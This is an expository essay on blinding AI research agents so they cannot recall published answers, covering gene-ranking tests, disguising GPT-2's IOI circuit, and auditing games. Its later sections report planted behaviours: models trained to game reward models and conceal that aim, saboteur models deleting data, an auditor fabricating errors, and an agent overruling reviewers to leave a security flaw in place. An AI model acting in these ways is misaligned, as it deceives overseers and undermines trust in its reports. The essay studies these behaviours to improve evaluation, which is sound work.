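For each of four cancers, Cuccarese gave a Claude model 100 candidate genes, each described by seven numbers, and told it to choose the 20 best drug targets using only those numbers. Hiding the names changed two of the 20 genes for acute myeloid leukaemia, two for colorectal cancer, four for pancreatic cancer and five for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The average change was 16%. With and without names, the lists included all 11 approved drug targets that Cuccarese was checking for.

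Cuccarese concludes that blinding does not reduce the recovery of known targets. But both versions found every one, so the test could not show a difference between them. The 100 candidates also came from the scoring program, which Cuccarese had tuned to rank approved targets highly, so the known targets probably looked strong on the numbers alone.

Among the genes whose rankings changed most when the model could see their names, famous genes tended to rise and obscure ones to fall. PTEN, a famous cancer gene, rose from 15th to third for glioblastoma, and RNF43 rose from 20th to sixth for pancreatic cancer. DPP8, an obscure gene with some of the strongest numbers in the glioblastoma table, fell from third to ninth.

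A similar test on shares produced a larger change. The model picked the 20 best-value companies from about 500 large American ones, using figures on price, growth, profitability and dividends. Cuccarese had rescaled the figures within each sector to make the companies harder to recognise. Over five repetitions, hiding the tickers changed an average of seven of the 20 companies, or 35%.

Neither test separates the effect of the names from ordinary variation between runs. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and Cuccarese ran each version of the cancer test only once. The blinded and unblinded lists differed by about three genes on average. If two blinded lists would also have differed by about three genes, the names may have had no effect on which genes were listed.

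The share test has the same problem despite its five repetitions, because Cuccarese reports no comparison between two blinded lists. Two companies rose in four of the five runs when their tickers were visible, which Cuccarese takes as a sign of systematic bias. But a company equally likely to rise or fall would rise in at least four of five runs about 19% of the time. Among a few dozen companies near the top of the lists, several would do so by chance.

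The model's stated reasons are better evidence. Its remark about existing KRAS drugs shows that seeing the gene's name brought outside knowledge into the answer, but it's uncertain how much this knowledge changed the ranking. All the results come from Claude models, and other models may have learned more or less about the same genes.

Cuccarese suggests that names matter most when the data are ambiguous, since glioblastoma had the weakest signal and the largest change. This is plausible, and it would be a problem for interpretability, where results are often ambiguous. But four single runs can't establish it, and the colorectal list changed as little as the leukaemia list even though the colorectal signal was weaker.

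### Clues that renaming misses

The KRAS example also shows how easily blinding can miss a clue. The blinded model still received the mutation frequency that identifies KRAS, 42.1%, and quoted it when explaining its choice.

The blinded model may even have identified the gene. Cuccarese's table comparing the two answers lists a mutation hotspot at codon 12, a well-known feature of KRAS, as a point both made, but codon 12 is not among the seven numbers. The table may describe a different run with more data, since it gives the mutation frequency as 38%. If it doesn't, the blinded model identified the gene and still ranked it only fifth, so hiding the name weakened the influence of memory without removing it.

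Running text is harder to disguise than a table. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) compares two ways of masking texts about companies, and its results suggest that which words are masked matters more than how many. A standard name-detection program masked about 19% of the text, but GPT-4o-mini could still name the company in 66.88% of cases. A language model working in repeated passes masked about 12%, and GPT-4o-mini could name only 9.04% of the companies.

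*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) gives a likely reason. Detection programs find names, email addresses and dates, but miss contextual cues that let a language model infer the rest. These cues can't simply all be deleted, because they often carry the content that makes the text worth reading. The sentences about Mary and John are an extreme case of this.

An agent can also pick up clues from its surroundings. In Contrast Security's *Contaminated by Design*, engineer Shane Schisler describes a case from the company's own research. A group of agents had to review and repair a program with a known flaw that let an attacker make the server send requests it shouldn't. Three reviewing agents each reported the flaw as critical, but the coordinating agent overruled them and the flaw stayed. The coordinator wrote in its reasoning that the flaw was "intentional per the spec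 and per the research purpose of the repository".

The files were in a directory called "vulnfactory", the name of the company's research project on vulnerabilities. Schisler's team renamed the directory "work", and in later runs the agents repaired the flaws as expected.

This is a single anecdote, and Schisler doesn't report the number of runs before or after the change. The coordinator also cited the specification, so the directory name may not have been the only cause. Still, the explanation is believable, and the team found it only by reading the agent's reasoning. Schisler writes that without that record, the team might have published the failure as a finding about unreliable agents.

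### An illustration: disguising the IOI circuit

Suppose a team wants to know whether an agent can work out what head 9.9 does from its experiments, although the underlying model can list the IOI circuit from memory. The disguise that follows is an illustration, and nobody has tested it. It assumes an agent like the one Haklay and colleagues built, which reaches GPT-2 Small through a few fixed tools. The team would have to deal with at least these leaks:

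| Leak | Where the agent could find it | Possible disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Prompt, tool documentation, loading messages | Call it "the model" everywhere |
| Layer and head number | Prompt, tool calls, labels on internal readings | A random code for each head |
| Size of the model | Configuration file, shape of the readings, vocabulary | Tools that return only the reading requested |
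| Familiar sentences | Prompt | New sentences with the same structure |
| Hints about the hypothesis | Instructions | Neutral wording |
| Project name | File paths, error messages | Neutral names such as "work" |
| Published answer | Web search, tutorials on the disk | No web access, no tutorials |
| Earlier sessions | Saved memory, old transcripts | A fresh session in an empty directory |

Tool output needs particular care because it can reveal which model the agent is studying. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* demonstrates the software library on which Haklay and colleagues built their tools, and an agent with direct access to that library would see much the same output. Loading the model prints a message that contains "gpt2-small". The labels on internal readings include the layer number, and the shape of a reading shows how many heads each layer has. The notebook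 also names the IOI task and uses a sentence about John and Mary to explain activation patching, so blocking the web would not help much if an agent found a copy on its disk.

Haklay and colleagues' documentation for the tools uses "gpt2-small" as an example model name. They also repeatedly instruct the agent to test whether a component passes on "semantic or positional information". Wang and colleagues drew a very similar distinction when they explained how some heads in the circuit steer attention away from the repeated name. The instruction may be good general advice, but for those heads it hints at part of the published answer.

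Haklay and colleagues gave Claude no web access, and a blinded agent needs the same restriction. Saved memory is easier to overlook. Some agent programs keep notes between sessions, and a note from an unblinded run could reveal the real task.

### Relabelling the heads

The agent still needs a way to tell the tools which head to examine. A wrapper, a small program between the agent and the tools, could let the agent ask for "component K" and translate this into layer 9, head 9. It could also remove labels and shapes from the results before the agent sees them.

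The layer helps the agent work out which components could influence which, but if the team left it visible and hid only the head number, an agent that remembered the circuit could still give the right answer for nearly every head. In the 18-head version of the circuit that Haklay and colleagues used, 16 heads are in layers where all the listed heads belong to the same group. For example, both of the heads listed for layer 9 are name movers.

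A wrapper is not enough if the agent writes its own code and runs it directly on the model, since it can then see each head's position. The team could instead shuffle the heads inside the model. This is possible because a layer simply adds up what its heads produce. In GPT-2 Small, with 12 heads per layer,

attention output of a layer = h₀(x) + h₁(x) + … + h₁₁(x)

where x is the information that reaches the layer and each h is one head's contribution. The order of the terms makes no difference to a sum. A head consists of four sets of weights, which determine what it looks for, what it matches against, what it copies and where it writes the result. As Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, show, moving all four together to a new position leaves the model's function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter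 Spaces* (2025) describes the same property for this kind of attention in general. Twelve heads can be in any of 12!, or about 479 million, different orders, and the team can choose a new order for each layer.

A team that shuffles a model's internal coordinates has to keep each attention head's coordinates together. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) tests this on a tiny attention layer with two heads, each of which uses four coordinates. Of the 40,320 ways to reorder the eight coordinates, only the 1,152 that kept each head's four together left the output unchanged. The team should therefore run the original and the shuffled copy on the same sentences and check that the outputs agree, apart from tiny rounding differences.

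The team can't shuffle the layers in the same way, because each layer works on the output of earlier ones. For example, the name movers in layers 9 and 10 depend on heads in layers 7 and 8 to steer them away from the repeated name. An agent with direct access to a shuffled model would therefore still see that its head was in layer 9. If it also recognised the model, it would have most of the published answer.

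The agent would probably recognise the model. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists GPT-2's default settings as 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, a width of 768, a vocabulary of 50,257 entries and a maximum input of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments). Shuffling the heads changes none of these numbers. Restricting the agent's tools can hide most of them, but how the model splits unusual words into fragments might still reveal which vocabulary it uses.

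An agent can recognise a model's architecture without knowing which model it is. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the IOI task in GPT-2 Small and in five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random starting point. They also compared ten training runs of another language model and found that the number of heads needed for the same task ranged from one to at least three. If an agent knew that it might be studying one of several such models, the published head numbers would be a much less reliable guide.

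An agent with its own copy of GPT-2 Small could undo the shuffle. Li and Shen match the heads of two models by using the weights to calculate what each head attends to and what it writes, then choosing the pairing with the smallest total difference. With two copies of the same model, the correct pairing would leave practically no difference. Changing the coordinates that each head uses internally would disguise the weights further and preserve the model's function, but it wouldn't prevent this matching, which compares quantities that the change doesn't affect. The agent must therefore not be able to download the original model.

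For this task, restricted tools with coded heads would therefore blind the agent better than a shuffled model would, but the agent could no longer invent experiments that the tools don't support.

### Rewriting the sentences

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, which they filled in from a pool of 100 first names and 20 places and objects. In 13 of the templates, one of two people gives the other something. An agent that has read about the circuit could easily recognise these sentences, whatever the names are.

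The head doesn't seem to respond to companies, so the team would have to keep two people, name one twice and end the sentence where the other's name belongs. "Anna shared an office with Paul until Paul sold his half to" has this structure without the shop or the drink.

The team would need to check that the new sentences still produce the behaviour before giving them to the agent. GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the more than 100,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues tested, and the name movers' attention to the correct name averaged 0.59. If the figures for the new sentences were much lower, the disguise would have changed the task.

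Similar figures would not guarantee that the model used the same circuit. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the IOI circuit separately for each sentence and found that it differed distinctly between sentence formats. In GPT-2, the circuit depended heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M it was more sensitive to small changes in wording. This suggests that the team could reword sentences fairly freely for GPT-2 if it kept the names in the original order, but that doing so would be riskier for Pythia. Translation would be riskier still, because Franco and colleagues found that the circuits for different languages shared components but the signals passed between them were often specific to one language.

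If the circuit did change, the answer key might be wrong for the new sentences, and an agent that accurately described what it saw could lose marks for disagreeing with the 2022 paper. Before accepting the published descriptions as the key, the team could repeat some of Wang and colleagues' main tests, such as disabling the name movers, on the new sentences.

The sentence structure remains a clue. An agent that knows the IOI task might recognise it from any sentence that names two people, one of them twice. The team could mix in unrelated sentences, such as ones with expanded acronyms or ranges of years, so that the prompt alone did not reveal the task. But the agent would see which sentences made the head respond, and could work out the task from that.

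Replacing the words with codes, as in Cuccarese's tables, would be more thorough. The agent would see only that the head put 0.87 of its attention on word 2, and that words 4 and 9 were identical. It could still conclude that the head picks out the word that isn't repeated, but not that the words have to be people's names. It also couldn't write new sentences to test its ideas. The team could have the agent describe the head from the codes first and then reveal the words, as in sequential unmasking.

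### Who holds the key and who judges

The key links each code to its layer and head, and each session to its condition. Someone who takes no part in the analysis should keep it on a machine the agent can't reach. The wrapper needs the part of the key that identifies the heads, so it should run on that machine too. The random seed also has to stay secret, because an agent with the seed and the shuffling program could recreate the codes.

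Cuccarese's protocol is less strict about this. Its add-on for Claude Code reads the data, assigns the codes, writes both prompts and compares the answers in a single turn, so the agent that prepares the disguise has seen the real names. The blinding can only work if a separate session does the ranking and has no access to the file that links codes to names.

The key holder would start several blinded and several unblinded sessions in random order. The unblinded control should use the same new sentences, with the model's name, the layer and the head number restored. If it used the original sentences about Mary and John, a difference in the results might come from the sentences instead of those details. More sessions, with the original sentences but without those details, would show how much the familiar wording contributes. Repeating each version would also show how much the answers vary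 between identical sessions, which Cuccarese's cancer test could not show.

Once the agent has committed to a description of every component, the key holder could reveal the layers, giving the agent the information it needs to work out how the components fit together.

The judge should not know which findings came from blinded sessions, or which model or task the published descriptions concern. Wording can reveal this, because an unblinded agent may write "head 9.9" or "name mover" where a blinded one writes "component K". The key holder should first record any such terms, since they may be signs of recall, and then rewrite all the findings and the published descriptions in the same neutral wording.

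A judge that recalls the circuit, as GPT-5 seems to, might recognise even a neutral description of a name mover. This matters less if the judge only has to match each finding to one of six descriptions, listed in random order. The team could add a few plausible but false descriptions, so that a vague finding is less likely to be matched to the right one by elimination.

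## Can synthetic or unpublished targets replace a disguise?

A disguise for the IOI circuit needs so many precautions because the answer has been published. If nobody has published the answer, neither the agent nor the judge can recall it, and the team can leave the sentences, layers and tools as they are. Researchers have built small networks around a circuit they chose, trained faults into large chat models, and taken questions from papers that were not yet public. These targets prevent recall, at least for a while, but the agent can still make informed guesses, and some targets give it new clues.

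### Networks built around a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) released *InterpBench*, a set of 86 small transformers whose circuits they had chosen in advance. They built 85 of these from short programs for tasks such as counting or sorting. An existing tool, Tracr, converts such programs directly into transformer weights, but most of those weights are zero, very unlike the weights of a trained network. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a new transformer for each program and forced it to work through the same steps.

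One of the programs, for example, calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x. It marks every x and then averages the marks. The researchers assign the marking to one component of the new network and the averaging to another. During training, they run the network on one input, such as "x a x a", but replace the marking component's output with the output it produces for a different input, such as "a a a a". The program normally outputs 0.5 for the first input. With the marks from the second input, it outputs 0, so the network has to output 0 too.

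An earlier version of this method swapped only the components that had an assigned step, which left the others free to do part of the work. Gupta and colleagues also swap the unassigned components and penalise any change in the answer. The training minimises

loss = error on the task + error after swapping assigned components + w × error after swapping unassigned components

where w sets the strength of the penalty. For their 16 main models, they continued until the network passed every swap of both kinds on a separate set of inputs. The finished weights look much more like those of an ordinary network than Tracr's do. Most models took between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics card, so a team can make new ones when it needs them.

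The 86th model performs the IOI task. Its weights are new, but its circuit is a simplified copy of the published one, including a name mover, so an agent could still recall the answer from memory. Khan and colleagues left IOI out of their tests for this reason. To rule out recall, the mechanism has to be new as well as the weights. A team could train a network to complete the sentences about Mary and John using a different mechanism, so that an agent that reported the published circuit would be wrong. Nobody seems to have tried this with a research agent.

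Khan and colleagues' agent had to explain 163 components in 84 of the other models. Of the four language models they tried, the best at identifying components' roles was right for 79% of the components, and the best at describing whole tasks was right for 83% of the tasks.

Informed guessing could account for much of the first figure. The answer key contains 72 "mappers", 33 "combiners" and 15 "indicators", which total 120, the number of MLPs (components that process each position in the text separately). The 32 "aggregators" and 11 "routers" total 43, the number of attention heads. If the roles do divide this way, an agent that called every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would score 64% without running an experiment, compared with 67% for the weakest of the four models.

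The agent also saw five examples of each task's input and output, and could probably name some of the tasks from those alone. The written descriptions of individual components are harder to guess, so the best average score for these, 0.59 out of 1, is probably the most informative of the three results.

These networks are also very simple, with about two components in the average circuit, compared with 18 heads in the version of the IOI circuit that Haklay and colleagues used. Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model. Their agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components. But other researchers had published that circuit in 2025, so the agent may have remembered it.

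### Models with planted behaviours

In 2025 Anthropic ran a blind auditing game, in which human researchers had to find a fault planted in a full-sized chat model. One team wrote documents about 52 invented errors of reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when the dish is an omelette. The team taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that these errors were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The team also trained it never to admit this aim.

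Four other teams then investigated the model. They knew that something was wrong with it, but an information barrier kept others from telling them how it had been made. Three teams worked out that the model was exploiting errors in reward models, and listed the errors, by finding the small part of the training data that described them. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. The barrier therefore did not hide the answer from teams that could search the data. Anthropic warns that the cause of a real fault may not be written down so conveniently.

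Anthropic later gave the same game to an automated investigator, which won 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses. When many agents worked in parallel and another step pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Fresh sessions may help because each one can start with a different idea. But Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be higher than they would be on a game the developers had never seen.

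For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of the 14 behaviours into four models, each in a different way. Two of the four learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other two learned from 40,000 invented documents describing it. Within each pair, the two models then received different kinds of training against confessing.

How a model was trained strongly affected how easy it was to audit. Averaged over all the tools, the agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which was trained on documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which was trained on conversations. With only ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs across all the models. The best additional tool, which had the target continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Nearly all the improvement came from the models trained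 on documents, probably because raw text resembles their training data.

Another tool makes the target write the user's next message. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When the target wrote as a user, it produced messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the planted behaviour. This is a legitimate way to investigate a model, but it worked because the training conversations had contained such users. A fault that developed in some other way might not leave a similar clue.

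### What a target reveals about its making

Internal activity can reveal even more. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that other researchers or they themselves had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller dataset, to give them some unusual property. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and calculated

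trace = average activity after fine-tuning − average activity before

for each of the first five tokens. They translated the trace into words, and also added an amplified version of it to the model's activity while the model answered everyday questions. One model had learned false facts about baking. Its trace translated into words such as "culinary", and when they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the amplified version wrote about cake.

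An agent running on GPT-5 used these results to work out what each model had learned. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models when it could ask each one up to five questions, and for 82% without asking any. An agent that could only chat with the models, but could ask 50 questions, did so for 39%.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time, whatever the text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Adding an equal amount of unrelated text to the fine-tuning data weakened the traces so much that the agents' average grade no longer passed the mark for naming the subject. But the added text could also weaken what the model was supposed to learn. In a small Llama model, even one unrelated text for every ten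 training documents removed the trace and made the model learn the false facts less firmly.

Keeping the answer secret doesn't stop an agent from reading the trace, because the agent doesn't need to recall anything. It learns what somebody trained the target on, and this may be much easier than finding a fault that nobody planted. Withholding the original model would prevent this particular comparison, but that is difficult when the original is public, as Llama 3.3 is, unless the agent can reach the target only through restricted tools. The AuditBench tools that read internal activity did not make the comparison, and most of them helped little. Sheshadri and colleagues still list such traces among the limitations of their models.

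### An agent that expects a fault

The AuditBench instructions repeatedly remind the agent that "there IS a specific quirk", tell it to keep looking even if it is certain it has found the planted behaviour, and encourage it to finish with close to the maximum number of guesses. A run succeeds if any of the agent's ten guesses matches the behaviour, even if the other nine are wrong.

This scoring also favours informed guesses. The planted behaviours include flattery, agreeing with users who are wrong, and cheating on programming tests, all familiar concerns in AI safety. An agent that never contacted the target could get some of these right with ten guesses. Running such an agent would show how much of the 35.5% success rate depends on investigating the target.

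In a transcript that Anthropic published from its own investigator agent, the agent's first note described its subject as "a language model with intentional alignment issues". By the end, about 780 steps later, the agent had listed 139 problematic behaviours, although the documents had described only 52 errors. Some of the extra items could be real side effects of the training, but others, such as preferring long answers to short ones, are common in chatbots. The agent also treated the model's belief that it was 2025 as a sign of confusion, though Anthropic published the work that year.

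An expectation of planted errors can also lead a model to invent them. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted a misspelling, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir" in each of 60 academic papers, then asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors. It found 21 of 36 in the first 12 papers, which it received singly or in small batches, and 4 of 144 in the other 48, which it received in batches of eight. It also confidently reported absurd phrases, such as "telepathic squirrel", that were in none of the papers.

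Parekh and colleagues describe this as a collapse in performance as batch size grew, but one of the small batches had seven papers, and the model found 15 of the 21 errors in it. One extra paper is unlikely to have made so much difference. The model had to fetch the papers from web addresses and, as Parekh and colleagues acknowledge, it may have failed to open them. Whatever the cause, the model invented errors of the expected kind.

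### Control targets in practice

Giving the agent some targets without a planted fault measures how often this happens:

false-alarm rate = control targets with a reported fault ÷ all control targets

The false-alarm rate affects how much an accusation should change our confidence that a model has a hidden fault. In the odds formula, the factor L for an accusation is the share of faulty models the agent accuses divided by its false-alarm rate. Suppose an agent accuses 58 of 100 faulty models and 50 of 100 harmless ones. L is then 1.16, so an accusation is almost no evidence of a fault. If the agent accuses only 5 of the harmless models, L is 11.6. AuditBench has no controls, so it can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate, and adding controls would require new instructions that let the agent report no fault.

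Controls worked better in another part of Anthropic's work on automated auditing, where an agent writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. Anthropic found that the test could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The agent is told which behaviour to test for, which makes its job easier than an open-ended audit.

In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues audited five models for sabotage in an open-ended search that included two controls. All five models came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. They trained three of the models to sabotage that work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. One control was the internal version itself, and the other had received further training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude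 should behave.

The automated auditor tested the models with about 700 starting instructions and the same settings as a real pre-release audit. Its own instructions therefore presumably did not mention a planted saboteur, unlike those for AuditBench. Only the most blatant of the three saboteurs stood out in its summary reports and average scores. It had noted clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but this evidence got lost among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other misbehaviour.

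A human auditor then read the conversations with the most worrying scores and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The auditor put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each control. The controls still drew some suspicion, partly because the internal version had given a plainly false report when asked to act as a monitor.

The controls were imperfect because they behaved worse than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. This made the audit harder, and Treutlein and colleagues say the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if it had compared the saboteurs with the released Sonnet 4.5. But the two harmless models would also have looked suspicious in that comparison, so the auditor could have succeeded just by noticing that a model had had unusual training. A good control therefore needs the same kind of training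 as the faulty models, with the same side effects, but without the fault. The control trained on documents about the constitution came close to this for the one saboteur that was also trained on documents.

Two controls are also too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both controls a quarter of the time.

### Unpublished research questions

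A planted fault tests whether an agent can find something that the test's makers already know. In most research, nobody knows the answer beforehand. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not made public. Those authors then graded the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

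One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and web access. The authors gave the two papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents could not look up the findings, but their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. Someone who knows the earlier literature can often guess where researchers will look next, even if the results are secret. The question itself is also a clue, because a request to design a detector suggests that one is possible.

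In these runs, neither clue led to a biased positive result. The agents abandoned their first ideas after testing them on small artificial or hand-picked datasets, and wrote papers about negative results. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented data to support a more attractive claim. This differs from the optimism Goodfire saw in its agents, but negative conclusions can be premature too. After a few signals failed, one agent concluded that no useful signal existed, which the author who graded it called a "huge leap".

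The grading was not blind. The authors knew an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approach to the same question. Research quality is a subjective outcome, and in clinical trials unblinded assessors exaggerated most on subjective outcomes. The agents' own reviewing tools also mostly rejected the papers and raised many of the same objections, so bias alone seems unlikely to explain the low scores, though it would be a greater concern if the result had been closer.

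The agents also knew they were being evaluated and by which criteria. Kirgis and colleagues argue that hiding this from capable models is increasingly infeasible, and that explaining the criteria gave the agents a fair chance. Telling the agents is reasonable for a test of ability, but it means the study can't show how they would have behaved if they had thought the task was ordinary work.

### Realism, secrecy and publication

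The more realistic a target is, the harder it usually is to replace. A team can train a new InterpBench-style network overnight and know its circuit exactly, but the network does only one small task. A shadow evaluation uses a real research question, but it needs authors willing to share unpublished work and spend days grading. They also have to judge the quality of the agent's work rather than check it against their own answer, which might be wrong. Models with planted behaviours are in between, because they are large and can hold a conversation but their faults are artificial.

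All of these targets become less useful once they are published. The paper on personas came out after the experiment, so an agent with web access could now find its results, and future models may learn them in training. The other paper was still unpublished when Kirgis and colleagues reported their results, so they withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs. This protected the unpublished work but kept other researchers from checking the evaluation.

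The auditing games are becoming less useful in the same way, as their hidden behaviours become public. Anthropic has publicly described the chocolate recipes, and its published transcript lists dozens of the other behaviours. A future agent that has learned this material may be able to name the hidden objective after seeing one omelette recipe with chocolate in it. Sheshadri and colleagues have published all 14 of their behaviours along with the models.

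Disguising a published target raises the same difficulties as before. For example, a later agent might recognise the name PRISM-4, but removing the name might also remove the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the AuditBench models on documents about PRISM-4, and report that these documents produce the behaviour when a prompt tells the model to act as PRISM-4.

Publishing the method but keeping the individual targets private is safer. Gupta et al. and Sheshadri et al. have both released the code for making their models, so a team can write new programs or plant new behaviours. The new targets shouldn't resemble the old ones too closely, or an agent that knows the published examples could guess what kind of answer to expect. Asking a language model to invent the new targets, as Gupta et al. did with GPT-4 for 26 of their programs, may not help much if the research agent runs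 on a similar model and tends to produce the same ideas.

A team could make a private batch of targets and controls, test its agents on them, and release the batch with the results so that others can check the work. It would then need a new batch for the next generation of agents.

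## How can one tell whether the blind held?

A team that has disguised a published task or built a private target still has to test whether the agent worked out what it was studying. Interpreting any difference between blinded and unblinded results takes a separate test, because an agent may recognise the task and still report the same finding, while the disguise itself may alter results even when the agent recognises nothing.

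### Did the agent recognise the task?

A recall probe tests whether the agent's language model has learned the published finding and so could recognise it. Before the study, in a separate session without tools, the team asks the model about the finding by name, as Haklay and colleagues did with the IOI circuit. The team should try several wordings, since a model that fails to recall a finding under one wording may recall it under another.

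The probe needs its own comparison, because a model may answer fluently without drawing on memory. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *ALIAS*, showed Claude Opus 4.8 the first 40% of 111 published files and asked it to continue each one. For 46 files, the continuation shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the real file. But the same thing happened with 25 copies that existed nowhere else, in which they had replaced every name the files' authors had chosen, because files of this kind share a lot of standard text. For circuits, a team could ask the model about the real circuit and an invented one, and check whether it describes both with equal confidence.

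Masking a text or telling a model to ignore what it knows can't replace the probe. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites an experiment by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which language models often reproduced past economic figures almost exactly, and neither measure prevented it.

A guess probe tests whether the agent recognized what it was studying. After the agent submits its finding, the team asks which model and task it thinks it studied, and which clues led it to that guess. Asking earlier would reveal that there is something to guess.

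Guess probes in finance have shown that seemingly thorough disguises can fail. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) removed names, tickers, dates and price moves from news about large American companies, then asked language models to pick each company out of four from the same sector. Three commercial models were right in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. An open model was right in only 32%, so a disguise that works on one model can fail on another.

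In *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026) instead used an open question, asking a language model to identify the company in each of 327 masked transcripts of calls between executives and financial analysts. The model named the exact ticker for 66% of them. Its main task was to predict which companies would later have to correct their accounts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.665 with the masked transcript and 0.651 with only the company's name and the date. The second score shows how well the model could do without reading the transcript. The similarity of the scores doesn't prove that the model ignored the transcript when it had one, and the transcript still seemed to add something in a combined analysis. The equivalent test for head 9.9 is to give a session only the head's number and the name of the model it belongs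 to, and ask it to describe the head without running any experiments.

A correct guess doesn't always mean that the blind failed. Patients may guess their treatment because it worked, so *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) recommends asking them before its effects can influence their answer. Similarly, an agent that discovers from its experiments that head 9.9 copies the unrepeated name may then remember the 2022 paper and guess correctly at the end, even though the blind held until it made the discovery. To check for this, the team can run extra sessions that stop early, some after the prompt and some after the first results, and ask the agent for its guess at that point.

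The team should also search the agent's reasoning, messages and tool calls for terms such as "GPT-2", "IOI" and "name mover". A hit is good evidence that the agent recognized the task, and its position in the transcript shows whether this happened before or after the decisive experiment.

An agent can recognize its task without saying so, so a transcript that never mentions recognition is only weak evidence that the blind held. When Claude worked as Haklay and colleagues' agent, it seldom used the published terms, although it could list the circuit. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark suspected tests with a symbol. On one multiple-choice exam, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of the model's answers, but its reasoning mentioned a test question in only 17%. The size of this gap is artificial, because they had also trained the model to keep quiet about its suspicions. The original model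 mentioned a test question in 34.5% of cases, but nobody knows how often it noticed one.

A model's internal activity can't yet show whether the blind held either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that simple classifiers could use the activity of any of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 where chance is 0.5. But the two kinds of prompt came from different datasets, and as Donnelly and colleagues point out, a prompt's source doesn't show whether the model recognised it as a test.

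### Scoring the guesses

Medical researchers turn participants' guesses into a number. For one arm of a trial, meaning one treatment group, the index that Bang, Ni and Davis (2004) proposed in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials* is

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all participants

Suppose a team disguises some published circuits and some newly built ones, and asks each agent afterwards which kind it had. Of 20 agents with a published circuit, 12 say "published", 4 say "new" and 4 say they don't know. The index is (12 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.4. It would be 1 if every agent guessed right, −1 if every agent guessed wrong, and about 0 if they guessed at random.

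*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) lists informal limits of 0.2 and 0.3 for a successful blind, so an index of 0.4 suggests that this one failed. With only 20 agents, however, the 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.75.

One arm's index can also mislead if participants prefer one answer whatever they received. Petroff and colleagues cite an acupuncture trial in which 33 of 44 patients given real acupuncture guessed that it was real, as did 36 of 45 given a sham version. The patients' guesses hardly depended on what they had received, yet Bang's index is 0.5 for the first group and −0.6 for the second, which looks like a serious failure in both. Petroff and colleagues therefore subtract the sham group's share of "real" guesses from the other group's, which gives 75% − 80% = −5 points. Agents might well have a similar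 preference for "published", so the team should also ask the agents with new circuits.

Petroff and colleagues would also drop the "don't know" option. In one of their trials, 29% of patients chose it at one hospital and 72% at another, probably because staff asked the question differently. A team can give every agent the same wording, but some models may still choose that option more readily than others.

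Bang's index needs adapting when there are more than two possible answers. An agent that picks at random from six circuits is right one time in six and wrong five times in six, so its expected index is −0.67 instead of 0. Dehkordi and colleagues' weakest commercial model, which was right 62% of the time with four options, would score only 0.24. That is within the looser limit for a successful blind, although the model did more than twice as well as the baseline. A simple correction is

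adapted index = (correct − wrong ÷ (k − 1)) ÷ all participants

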